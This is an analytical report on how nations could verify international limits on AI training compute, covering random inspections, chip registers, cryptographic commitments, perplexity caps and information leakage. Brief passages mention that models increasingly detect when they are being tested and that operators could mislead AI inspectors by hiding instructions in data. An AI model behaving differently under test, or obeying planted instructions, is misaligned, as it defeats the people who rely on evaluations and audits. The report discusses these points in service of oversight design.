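Inspectors can't usually visit every site, so they choose some at random. Suppose a country lists 100 sites, two of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten. They miss both violators only if both are among the 90 sites they skip:

chance of missing both = (90 ÷ 100) × (89 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.81

The inspectors therefore have a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. They would have to visit about 69 sites to raise that chance to 90 per cent. If ten sites were breaking the rules, 20 visits would be enough.

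These figures hold only if both violating sites are on the list. If the country has left them off, inspectors can visit all 100 listed sites and find nothing. The earlier calculation, in which 14 random chips were enough to expose a large training run, also requires a complete list, because inspectors must be able to pick any of the country's 400,000 chips.

Without a list of sites, inspectors would have to sample locations from a map. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, divides North Korea and its surroundings into a grid of 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across. If two of the squares contained forbidden sites, inspectors who visited ten squares at random would find a site about once in 7,600 attempts. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding one, they would have to visit about 103,000 squares. Satellite images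 would let them rule out most of the empty squares, but small data centres look much like other buildings.

A state willing to hide a site from a threshold check would also leave it off an inventory, but requiring an inventory reduces what inspectors must prove if they find the site. Under a limit on training runs alone, an undeclared data centre is legal, and inspectors must establish what it has been used for, possibly after the operator has erased the records. If the agreement also requires states to list every data centre above a certain size, the undeclared site is itself a violation. Requiring tags on missiles works in a similar way, since any untagged missile is then illegal.

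Inspectors can also compare an inventory with other evidence, such as sales records and electricity use. If a distributor sold 30,000 chips to a company that declares 20,000, inspectors can ask about the other 10,000. A statement that no run exceeded the limit gives them much less to compare.

### A draft treaty built on an inventory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, gives the fullest design for an inventory. The draft agreement would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Its run limit of 10^24 FLOP is the strictest of those compared earlier. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would do the daily work.

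The inventory would cover every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips are in one place, share fast connections or work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to qualify. Within 120 days, each country would have to submit a register listing the location, type and number of its covered chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

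Countries would also have to bring the chips together in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them continuously. Large data centres could stay where they were, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

Scher and colleagues set out a timetable for finding the clusters, starting with the largest. The table compares this timetable with the time each cluster would need to reach the 10^24 limit if it trained in an 8-bit format at half its peak speed.

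| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for locating all clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most sizes, governments would find a cluster at about the time it could first break the limit. The largest clusters could break it within hours, so the plan relies on governments having located them before the agreement begins. Under the timetable, even this inventory would remain incomplete for up to two years, although the treaty text requires countries to register everything within 120 days.

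How much detail a register needs depends heavily on the limit. At 10^27 FLOP, every time in the table would be a thousand times longer, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach the limit. A register for that limit could therefore leave out clusters of this size, as long as their owners could not combine them. *Verification for International AI Governance* cautiously assumes that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one. If so, small data centres would matter under a high limit too.

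Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would still need to be found even if newly made chips quickly outnumbered them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject a voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. And they doubt that software could monitor chips in unknown places, since an owner could refuse to install it.

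The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered, including the registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues think both countries will insist on drawing their own conclusions from the evidence. This is almost the opposite of a threshold check, because the rival receives the information inspectors collect as well as the result. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, but the draft does not exempt them from the register.

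Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it strengthens deterrence. But it means the register would, by design, be useful for an attack, and Coe and Vaynman think this danger makes states refuse inspections.

The draft does not fully solve the problem of completeness either. Each government would search its own territory using sales records, power data, police work and interviews, and other countries would have to judge whether it had searched honestly. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, called verifying another government's search "kind of hard" and was unsure whether inspectors could find small data centres. The treaty would allow up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each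 country, but the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. With only two members on the council, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove a violation.

### A register held by a third party

A country might accept a full register if its rival never saw it. An international body could hold the list, inspect the sites and tell other governments only whether the country had complied. The IAEA is a partial model, since it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and its staff must keep what they learn confidential.

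*Verifying International Agreements on AI* allows for such a third party. It suggests that the technology for protecting model weights could also protect declarations of who owns which chips, if states wanted that. But it considers such declarations tolerable even without this protection, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The body would still need the complete list, so this arrangement only restricts who reads it. It also brings back the fears of spies and bias that Coe and Vaynman describe.

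Secrecy would also make it harder to find what the list omits. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national governments, whose intelligence services can search in ways that an international body cannot. If an American satellite photographed a suspicious building in China, American analysts who had never seen the list could not tell whether the building was on it. They would have to ask the body that held the list, and asking would reveal something about what American satellites can detect.

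### A sealed register opened site by site

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed their system for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, but American forces could have used such a list to choose targets if negotiations failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it gradually.

North Korea would fill in every square of the grid with either the details of a site or a statement that the square contained none. It would add a random number to each entry, so that nobody could guess the contents, and hash the result. It would then combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until only one hash remained. North Korea would publish only this final hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper. Any later change to an entry would produce a different final hash.

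To open one square, North Korea would reveal the entry and 18 of the other hashes. The United States could use these to recalculate the published hash and confirm that the entry had not been changed, without learning anything about the other squares. An entry can also have layers, so North Korea could first reveal a site's address and status, and wait until just before an inspection to reveal how many warheads were there. Each country could propose a hash function it trusted, and the two could be combined so that the combination would be secure as long as either function was.

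The sealed list also helps detect sites that North Korea left off it. If American intelligence suspected a location, the United States could name its coordinates and North Korea would have to reveal the entry for that square. If the entry described a site, the two countries could schedule an inspection. If it listed no site, inspectors would make a special visit. Philippe and colleagues expect the risk of exposure to encourage North Korea to list everything from the beginning. The agreement would need to limit the number of challenges, since a rival that could ask about every square could reconstruct the map.

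This is still a full inventory, because the state has to compile all of it. The seal only affects when others can read each part. Sealing does not expose a site the state left out, but it does preserve a false entry as evidence.

Each inspection also reveals some of the secret locations. If the country with 100 AI sites sealed a numbered list of them, inspectors could pick numbers at random and ask to open those entries. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of two violators, they would have to open 69 entries, and the rival would then know where 69 of the 100 sites were. The country could seal a new list each year, but data centres rarely move, so the old locations would remain accurate. Philippe and colleagues expect the inspecting country to have the complete list by the end of the process. This may suit a country that is dismantling its weapons sites as it reveals them,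 but AI data centres would still be in use.

A later design, the digital "Warhead Passport" proposed in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), is meant to track warheads without opening the entries. It combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state can show that it meets a treaty's limits without revealing sensitive data about its warheads or admitting intrusive inspectors. A similar system for chips might prove that the number of chips on a sealed register was below a facility limit. It would hide the list better than the North Korean scheme does, but the proof would still cover only the chips the owner had entered.

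### Chips tracked from the factory

Factory records have an advantage over both kinds of register because they don't depend on what the owner chooses to declare. Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In his talk, Scher estimated that about three factories worldwide produced the main processors for AI chips.

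The draft treaty would track each chip from fabrication through assembly to installation at a declared site, and stop production wherever tracking was impossible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a lighter version, in which inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Both versions create an inventory of new chips and make it more reliable, because a buyer cannot leave out a chip that the factory has recorded. However, a rival with access to the records could still learn where the chips went.

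If the factory marked every chip and built in one of the limit-enforcing devices described earlier, and any chip without one were illegal, the records would not need to include locations. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a related approach in which hardware undergoes strict checks on site, but outsiders cannot accurately determine its location. Outsiders would still know how many chips the factories had made. Of the three replies, only this one could avoid most of a full inventory.

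The main obstacle to remote monitoring is that sufficiently secure chips do not yet exist. Scher and colleagues accept that states might not need to gather their chips in declared facilities once remote monitoring is reliable. Citing a 2024 estimate, they think developing devices that could resist a state secretly trying to defeat them would take two to five years. Fitting the devices to existing chips might take another one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Their case for a full inventory therefore depends largely on the weakness of current hardware.

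Factory tracking would also have to cover every country that makes AI chips. China has a growing chip industry, so an agreement with the United States would require monitoring at Chinese factories. China would need similar confidence in the factories that supply American companies.

Chips made before tracking began would remain a problem. Suppose a country hid 100,000 H100s, and new production later raised the world's stock to 100 million H100-equivalents. The hidden chips would make up a thousandth of the total but could still perform 10^25 FLOP in less than three days and 10^27 in about 290 days. Sales records could help inspectors find them, but smugglers have probably brought at least 100,000 H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips could escape tracking, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. A full inventory of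 older chips could then be temporary, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. However, a state that had hidden chips would have reason to keep them running longer.

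## The case that a compute limit is too little to check

Even a complete record of a country's chips and the hours they ran would not show what they produced. Naci Cankaya of MIRI, who helped design the network taps described earlier, raises this problem in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. He lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would have to keep their models' written reasoning readable, register every model during and after training, run only approved models, and block certain uses, such as fraud or secret influence campaigns. A model's total training compute is little evidence of whether developers follow such rules. Cankaya therefore expects that totals will not be enough to guard against secret development or use of AI, and he wants verifiers to have evidence of every individual computation.

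A government that wants only a compute limit could answer that these are different rules, and that enforcing a size limit requires checking only how large runs are. That answer works only if runs below the limit cannot produce the systems the limit was meant to prevent.

### How lawful work outgrows a limit

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI calls this a gain in software efficiency, and it gradually loosens any fixed limit. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the limit achieves what would originally have taken:

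equivalent compute = limit × g^t

If the limit is 10^27 FLOP and training methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after one year a run at the limit can achieve what would have taken 3×10^27 FLOP with the original methods, and after two years, 9×10^27. A model that needed ten times the limit when the agreement began can be trained lawfully after about 2.1 years, even though nobody cheats and every threshold check is correct. That would take 3.3 years if g were 2, and one year if g were 10.

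Some leading models already use less compute than outsiders assumed. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP. The models McCandlish described used less than a tenth of that, so both proposals would have allowed them, though some might have needed a licence.

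A limit on training runs also leaves out the computing that a finished model uses, because it doesn't count as training. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a developer can have it make many attempts and keep the best. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 8×10^16 FLOP. A thousand such attempts take 8×10^19, less than a ten-millionth of a 10^27 limit.

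A facility limit restricts this use only loosely. Aguirre's limit would allow about 100,000 H100s at one site. At 10 per cent of their peak speed, these chips could generate about 12 million tokens a second with the same model. That is enough for roughly 250,000 copies to do AI research at once, each writing 50 tokens a second.

Further training can also improve an existing model without changing its pretraining loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text after the first and most general stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models from Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining loss and on Anthropic's own capability index. The table gives some of these figures, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

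| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3, a reasoning model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The comparison shows that a large part of a model's capability can come after pretraining, but not how much compute the later training took. Progress across the industry fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

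An agreement can count later training towards the limit, which also stops developers from splitting one run into several. It can't easily do this for models that already exist, because anyone who holds a strong model starts with most of the training compute already used. MIRI's draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach that limit in about 23 days, so verification would have to cover fairly small groups of chips.

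### Checking each piece of work

Cankaya's system builds on the hashes that network taps send to the verifier. The operator adds a manifest that links each stretch of traffic to a job, such as a user's question and the model's answer.

When the verifier challenges a hash, the matching data goes into an isolated auditing environment inside the operator's building. This environment contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hash and the manifest, reruns the recorded computation, and tests whether the work followed the agreement's rules. A finding leaves the environment only if the systems agree, and both governments receive the same copy. If there is no problem, the finding may contain only the hashes that the verifier challenged.

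For the repeated computation to match exactly, the operator has to record the type of chip, the model weights, the software versions, how the work was spread across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The environment also needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. A small, simple computer therefore gives the chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so that a compromised chip has to do the calculation and can't copy the expected answer.

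Governments can write the test for compliance as a program and change it later. The test could check whether some work was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on an approved list, or whether its answer helped with a forbidden task. Governments could also run a new test on old records, so a cheater would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. For questions that need judgement, Cankaya suggests AI inspectors and cites one design in which the inspector can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

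A few thousand random checks would probably expose violations that made up 0.1 per cent of the work, but could miss smaller ones. At the site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1 per cent is 12,000 tokens a second, the output of about 250 copies. That may be far too little to train a new frontier model, but could be plenty to design a weapon or run a propaganda campaign. A ban on certain uses would therefore need many more checks than a ban on large training runs.

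The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. It works best for checking the use of finished models, because their questions and answers cross the boundary of a small group of chips. To cover a large training run, verifiers would have to put the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster connections inside it. They would also need to tell cheating from malfunction, since a stray memory error could make a check fail. If the inspectors are AIs, an operator might mislead them by hiding instructions in the data.

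### Checking research itself

Training limits leave researchers free to look for more efficient methods that make those limits obsolete. In his 2026 workshop paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on such research. He cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty contains the most detailed inventory anyone has proposed, but it registers only groups of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a laboratory with eight could stay outside it.

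Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. The table gives examples from the three groups that involve monitoring. The fourth group is meant to keep dangerous models, data and methods from being developed or spreading.

| Target | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants | Researchers and officials, private premises, files and computers |
| Declared developers | Resident auditors, code review by AI, monitoring software | Code, experiment logs, research plans and employees' work devices |
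| Known chips | Review of training runs, scanning of models' use | Training code and data, users' questions and models' answers |

Some of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, which that country cannot refuse, although no member has ever requested one. Automated review could limit what human inspectors see, but a government that won't tell its rival how many chips it owns is unlikely to let that rival's software read its researchers' files.

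The search for secret projects would rely heavily on people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter, few enough to watch. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut their work to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need few people who could inform on it. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and he is unsure how easily governments could verify a ban.

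His best argument for trying is that small laboratories eventually need large machines. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and some of the most important innovations bring most of their benefit only in large runs. A secret group would therefore want to test its discoveries on big clusters, where inspectors could look for undeclared training methods. Enforcing the research ban would then rely on checks at large data centres, and inspectors, or software that both sides trust, would have to read the training code.

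### Limiting perplexity instead

If efficiency gains undermine a limit on compute, governments could limit what the compute achieves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. A tester gives the model a passage of N tokens and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

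loss = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which with natural logarithms is a perplexity of 2.7. This means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

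Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. They may have little time to do this. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

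OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking it.

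A limit on pretraining loss does not loosen as algorithms improve, unlike the compute limit in the earlier example. A developer who finds a better algorithm reaches the loss limit sooner and must still stop there. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). The staff member considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone.

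Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own, and described three drawbacks of using loss. It misses everything that reinforcement learning adds, which is the gap between GPT-4o and o3 in the table above. Developers can change the number by altering how they train the model or format the test. A cap on loss would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's record supports his first objection. thezvi observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later training and reasoning.

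Companies also can't compare their scores directly, because they test on different private code and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −120 for both. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

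A perplexity limit could still use a threshold check. An auditing environment like Cankaya's could in principle hold both the model and the secret text and release only whether the loss was below the limit. But the developer would choose which model to submit, so verifiers would also need evidence that the developer had no better one. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. This approach would be harder to game than a single number, but much harder for two governments to write into a treaty.

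### Lowering the limit

Defenders of compute limits can accept most of this criticism and still prefer to start with compute, because it is observable early. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, and a rival can often see a large data centre under construction. Verifiers can test a model's capability only once the model exists. Even then, as Scher acknowledges, no current test can establish the most a model could do, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

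A compute limit may also hold back some efficiency gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer confined to small runs would gain little from it. This effect strengthens a low limit much more than a high one, since a limit of 10^27 FLOP would still allow nearly everything that worked for the 2026 Claude models.

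The main answer to this objection is that governments can lower the limit as methods improve. For domestic regulation, Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. He also thinks regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, so he does not consider a lower threshold enough by itself.

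The next table shows what it would take to keep a limit of 10^27 FLOP equally strict if efficiency tripled every year. The figures are for H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed and using 1.4 kilowatts each. The last column gives the share of a year's computing that the hypothetical country with 400,000 H100-equivalents would need for one forbidden run.

| Years after signing | Limit in FLOP | H100s that reach it in a year | Power | Share of the country's computing |
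|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 79,000 | 111 MW | 20% |
| 1 | 3.3×10^26 | 26,000 | 37 MW | 7% |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 8,800 | 12 MW | 2% |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | 980 | 1.4 MW | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1.4×10^24 | 110 | 0.15 MW | 0.03% |

Each time the limit is lowered, smaller sites become able to break it. At the start, a forbidden run needs a site large enough for satellites to find. After four years, it needs only as much power as a large office building, and compute accounting has to explain nearly all compute. After six years, one of the 128-chip pods that Scher and Thiergart propose could break the limit within a year.

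The governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit. The right rate depends on how efficient the best training methods have become, and companies keep that secret. McCandlish said that publishing even Anthropic's rough figure put the company at a competitive disadvantage. With a fixed schedule, governments would not have to ask for such figures every year. But if efficiency rose tenfold a year while the schedule assumed threefold, a training run at the limit after two years would have about 11 times the effective compute the governments had intended to allow.

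## How much secrecy a yes-or-no answer preserves

McCandlish's rough figure, that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, was the kind of answer a threshold check gives, and it was still useful to competitors. A competitor that had assumed such models needed ten times as much compute could now change its plans. How much a yes-or-no answer reveals depends on what the other side already believed and what other information it can combine with the answer.

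The table compares what the three designs expose. The last column covers access, which varies with the method of checking.

| Information | Inventory: what the rival receives | Threshold check: what the rival receives | Absence check: what the rival receives | What inspectors or devices may see in the two narrower checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | The exact figure | At most an upper bound | Nothing, unless the ban covers chips themselves | The exact figure, if they use compute accounting |
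| Locations | Every site | None for a single national answer, every site for site-by-site answers | Each site under the ban, or none if the ban is nationwide | Every monitored site |
| Spare capacity | The total, but not how much of it is idle | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | How busy each chip was |
| Timing of work | When chips arrive or move | When a lawful answer changes | The periods when the ban applied | When each job started and ended |
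| Training methods | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the ban covers a method | Code, data and model weights, if they re-run the work |

An inventory reveals the most about hardware but hardly anything about timing or methods. The main risk of revealing timing and methods comes from the people or devices that examine the work in narrower checks.

Inspectors who count chips and install cameras have to know the building's address, but some methods need less access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one in which a chip proves its general location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. That may be enough to identify the country without identifying the building. However,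 anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from somewhere else.

*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests research into military data centres built in containers. Verifiers would monitor the computers, but the military could move the containers to undisclosed locations.

### From one bit to forty sites

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in bits. If every possibility is equally likely, the formula is:

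information = log2(possibilities before the answer ÷ possibilities after it)

Suppose a rival thinks a country has anywhere from 0 to 200,000 chips. The answer "below 100,000" halves the possibilities, so it removes one bit of uncertainty. An inventory would give the exact number, which would remove log2(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. The threshold check therefore withholds more than 16 bits.

A country reveals more by passing a stricter limit. "Below 150,000" reveals only 0.4 bits, but "below 20,000" reveals 3.3. Proof that the country has no chips reveals the full 17.6 bits, because it is also an exact count. Lowering the limit every year would also narrow the range each time the country passed. A rival that could choose its own thresholds could find the exact number with 18 questions by halving the range each time. The agreement therefore has to fix the limit and restrict the number of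 questions.

The number of bits in an answer depends on how many possibilities there are, regardless of how much each one matters. A single bit could have conveyed Britain's secret in 1932, that some of its stocks were too low for war. A rival deciding whether to risk a conflict might care more about one such answer than about the last ten binary digits of an inventory count.

Many narrow answers can also reveal more together than any one does alone. If inspectors certify that each of forty sites has fewer than 10,000 chips, the rival learns that there are forty sites and that the declared total is under 400,000 chips. If the certificates name the sites, the rival also learns where they are.

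The rival can make a better estimate than 400,000. If it assumes that each site is equally likely to have any number of chips up to 10,000, independently of the others, its best guess for the total is 200,000. High and low numbers tend to cancel out over forty sites, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the total is between about 164,000 and 236,000. The estimate would be too low if the country filled most sites almost to the limit. A single national answer, such as the range proof on combined chip-hours described earlier, would not give the rival the forty separate facts the estimate depends on.

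Monthly answers can reveal timing only if lawful behaviour can change them. A country that always obeys a limit of 10^27 FLOP gives the same answer every month, but its answers can vary for a lower tier where runs are allowed with a licence. Suppose it must report each month whether any run above 10^25 FLOP is under way, and it answers yes only from March to June. If one of its companies releases a new model in September, a rival can infer that the main training took about four months and that later training and testing took two or three more. Twelve monthly answers can form 4,096 different patterns, which is up to 12 bits of information a year.

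Some agreements would disclose timing deliberately. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, analyses an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. The agreement is meant to reduce surprise, so it would have to reveal the start dates.

### Combining the answer with other evidence

Daley argues that a rival can learn much more from narrow answers by comparing them with satellite images, electricity use, hiring, publications and movements of supplies. Repeated reports that give only totals may still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Together, such clues could show when a new model is due or how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis.

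Suppose inspectors have certified that a site has fewer than 10,000 H100s. Satellite images of its substation suggest that it can draw 21 megawatts, enough for 15,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Neither fact alone reveals spare capacity, but together they show that at least 7 megawatts either supplies something else or is available for more chips. If the operator then advertises for technicians to install servers, it becomes more likely that the power is for more chips.

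Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country could not lawfully prevent this by blocking the satellites. The draft borrows a rule from the 1972 treaty on missile defences that bars each side from interfering with the other's unilateral monitoring. Governments want that rule because satellites help expose cheating, but the same images make yes-or-no answers more revealing.

Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems. The risk depends on how the agreement protects the data. In the chip-hour example, even a computer with unlimited power could not recover the true total from the cryptographic commitments. Hashes of network traffic hide their contents only while nobody can break the hash or guess the contents. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also requires the operator to keep the original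 records for as long as verifiers might ask for them, so a thief might find years of training data and user requests in one place. Keeping the records for less time would reduce that danger but also limit how far back verifiers could look.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main requirement is what he calls filterability: both the technology and the rules of the institution that runs it should let monitors separate evidence of compliance from everything else they could learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He wants a technical body to test what information leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines answers with other data.

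Whether monitoring of AI chips could meet this standard against a hostile state is, in Daley's word, "conjecture". He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but says it does not establish that a whole agreement is filterable. The forty certificates above illustrate the difficulty, since each reveals little and the leak comes from adding them up.

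Companies have begun to test models in ways that reveal results without giving access to the underlying data. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations, in which an outside evaluator cannot see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. A sealed computing environment holds both, and cryptographic evidence shows each side that its data stayed private. But the environment belongs to Google's own cloud service, which a rival government would have little reason to trust. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, also reports that current technology of this kind is usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

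The software that Harack describes can reveal its answer and nothing else if the data already contain everything it needs. But some checks also depend on an outside measurement or an expert's judgement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can preserve secrecy in all such cases, even if both sides may compute for much longer than the original task took.

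They illustrate the proof with a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A business partner can order the same tests but does not know the molecule. A dishonest company could choose a molecule at random, claim that it had passed, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest one. The partner could expose the fraud only by ordering a test of that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any method that reliably catches the fraud must therefore sometimes reveal an honest company's secret too. The proof treats test results as random, so secrecy may still be possible for particular real measurements.

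Signatures offer a way around the problem. If the laboratory signs every result, the company can prove that it holds signed passing results for one molecule without identifying the molecule. In an AI agreement, a power meter or network tap could sign its readings, and the operator could then prove that their total is below the limit. Chiesa and colleagues note that the signer still sees what it measures, and that everyone must trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its key. Two rival governments would therefore still need a device they both trust.

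Monitors can also collect less information in the first place. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, power meters and similar sensors give only a coarse picture of a data centre, which helps when governments worry about leaks. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined another approach, based on challenges to a chip's memory. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers and promptly asks for them back. A chip that returns them all had no room to store another model at that moment. This could help with an absence check, and the verifier would learn little about the owner's work because it supplied the numbers.

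### When less access leads to demands for more

Daley describes a feedback loop that could undo these gains. A state that fears leaks restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Better analysis can restore some of that certainty, but it also makes the rival's other inferences harder to predict. The inspected state then assumes the worst about any new access, while the rival asks for more. Opponents at home can use the remaining doubt to demand even more access.

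The power-meter experiments show how a reasonable inspector could start such a loop. With the meter alone, an operator could still hide too much work, and reducing that amount required re-running the operator's code. An inspector who chose the meter to protect the operator's secrets would soon have a good technical reason to ask for them.

The loop does not always start when a verifier wants more assurance. With traffic hashes, doubling the number of random checks gives the same chance of catching an operator that misreports half as many records. The secure facility would handle more data, but the verifier would not need a new kind of access. Daley's loop is therefore most dangerous for methods that can become more accurate only by revealing another secret. He expects separation and joint testing to slow the loop, but does not claim they would stop it.

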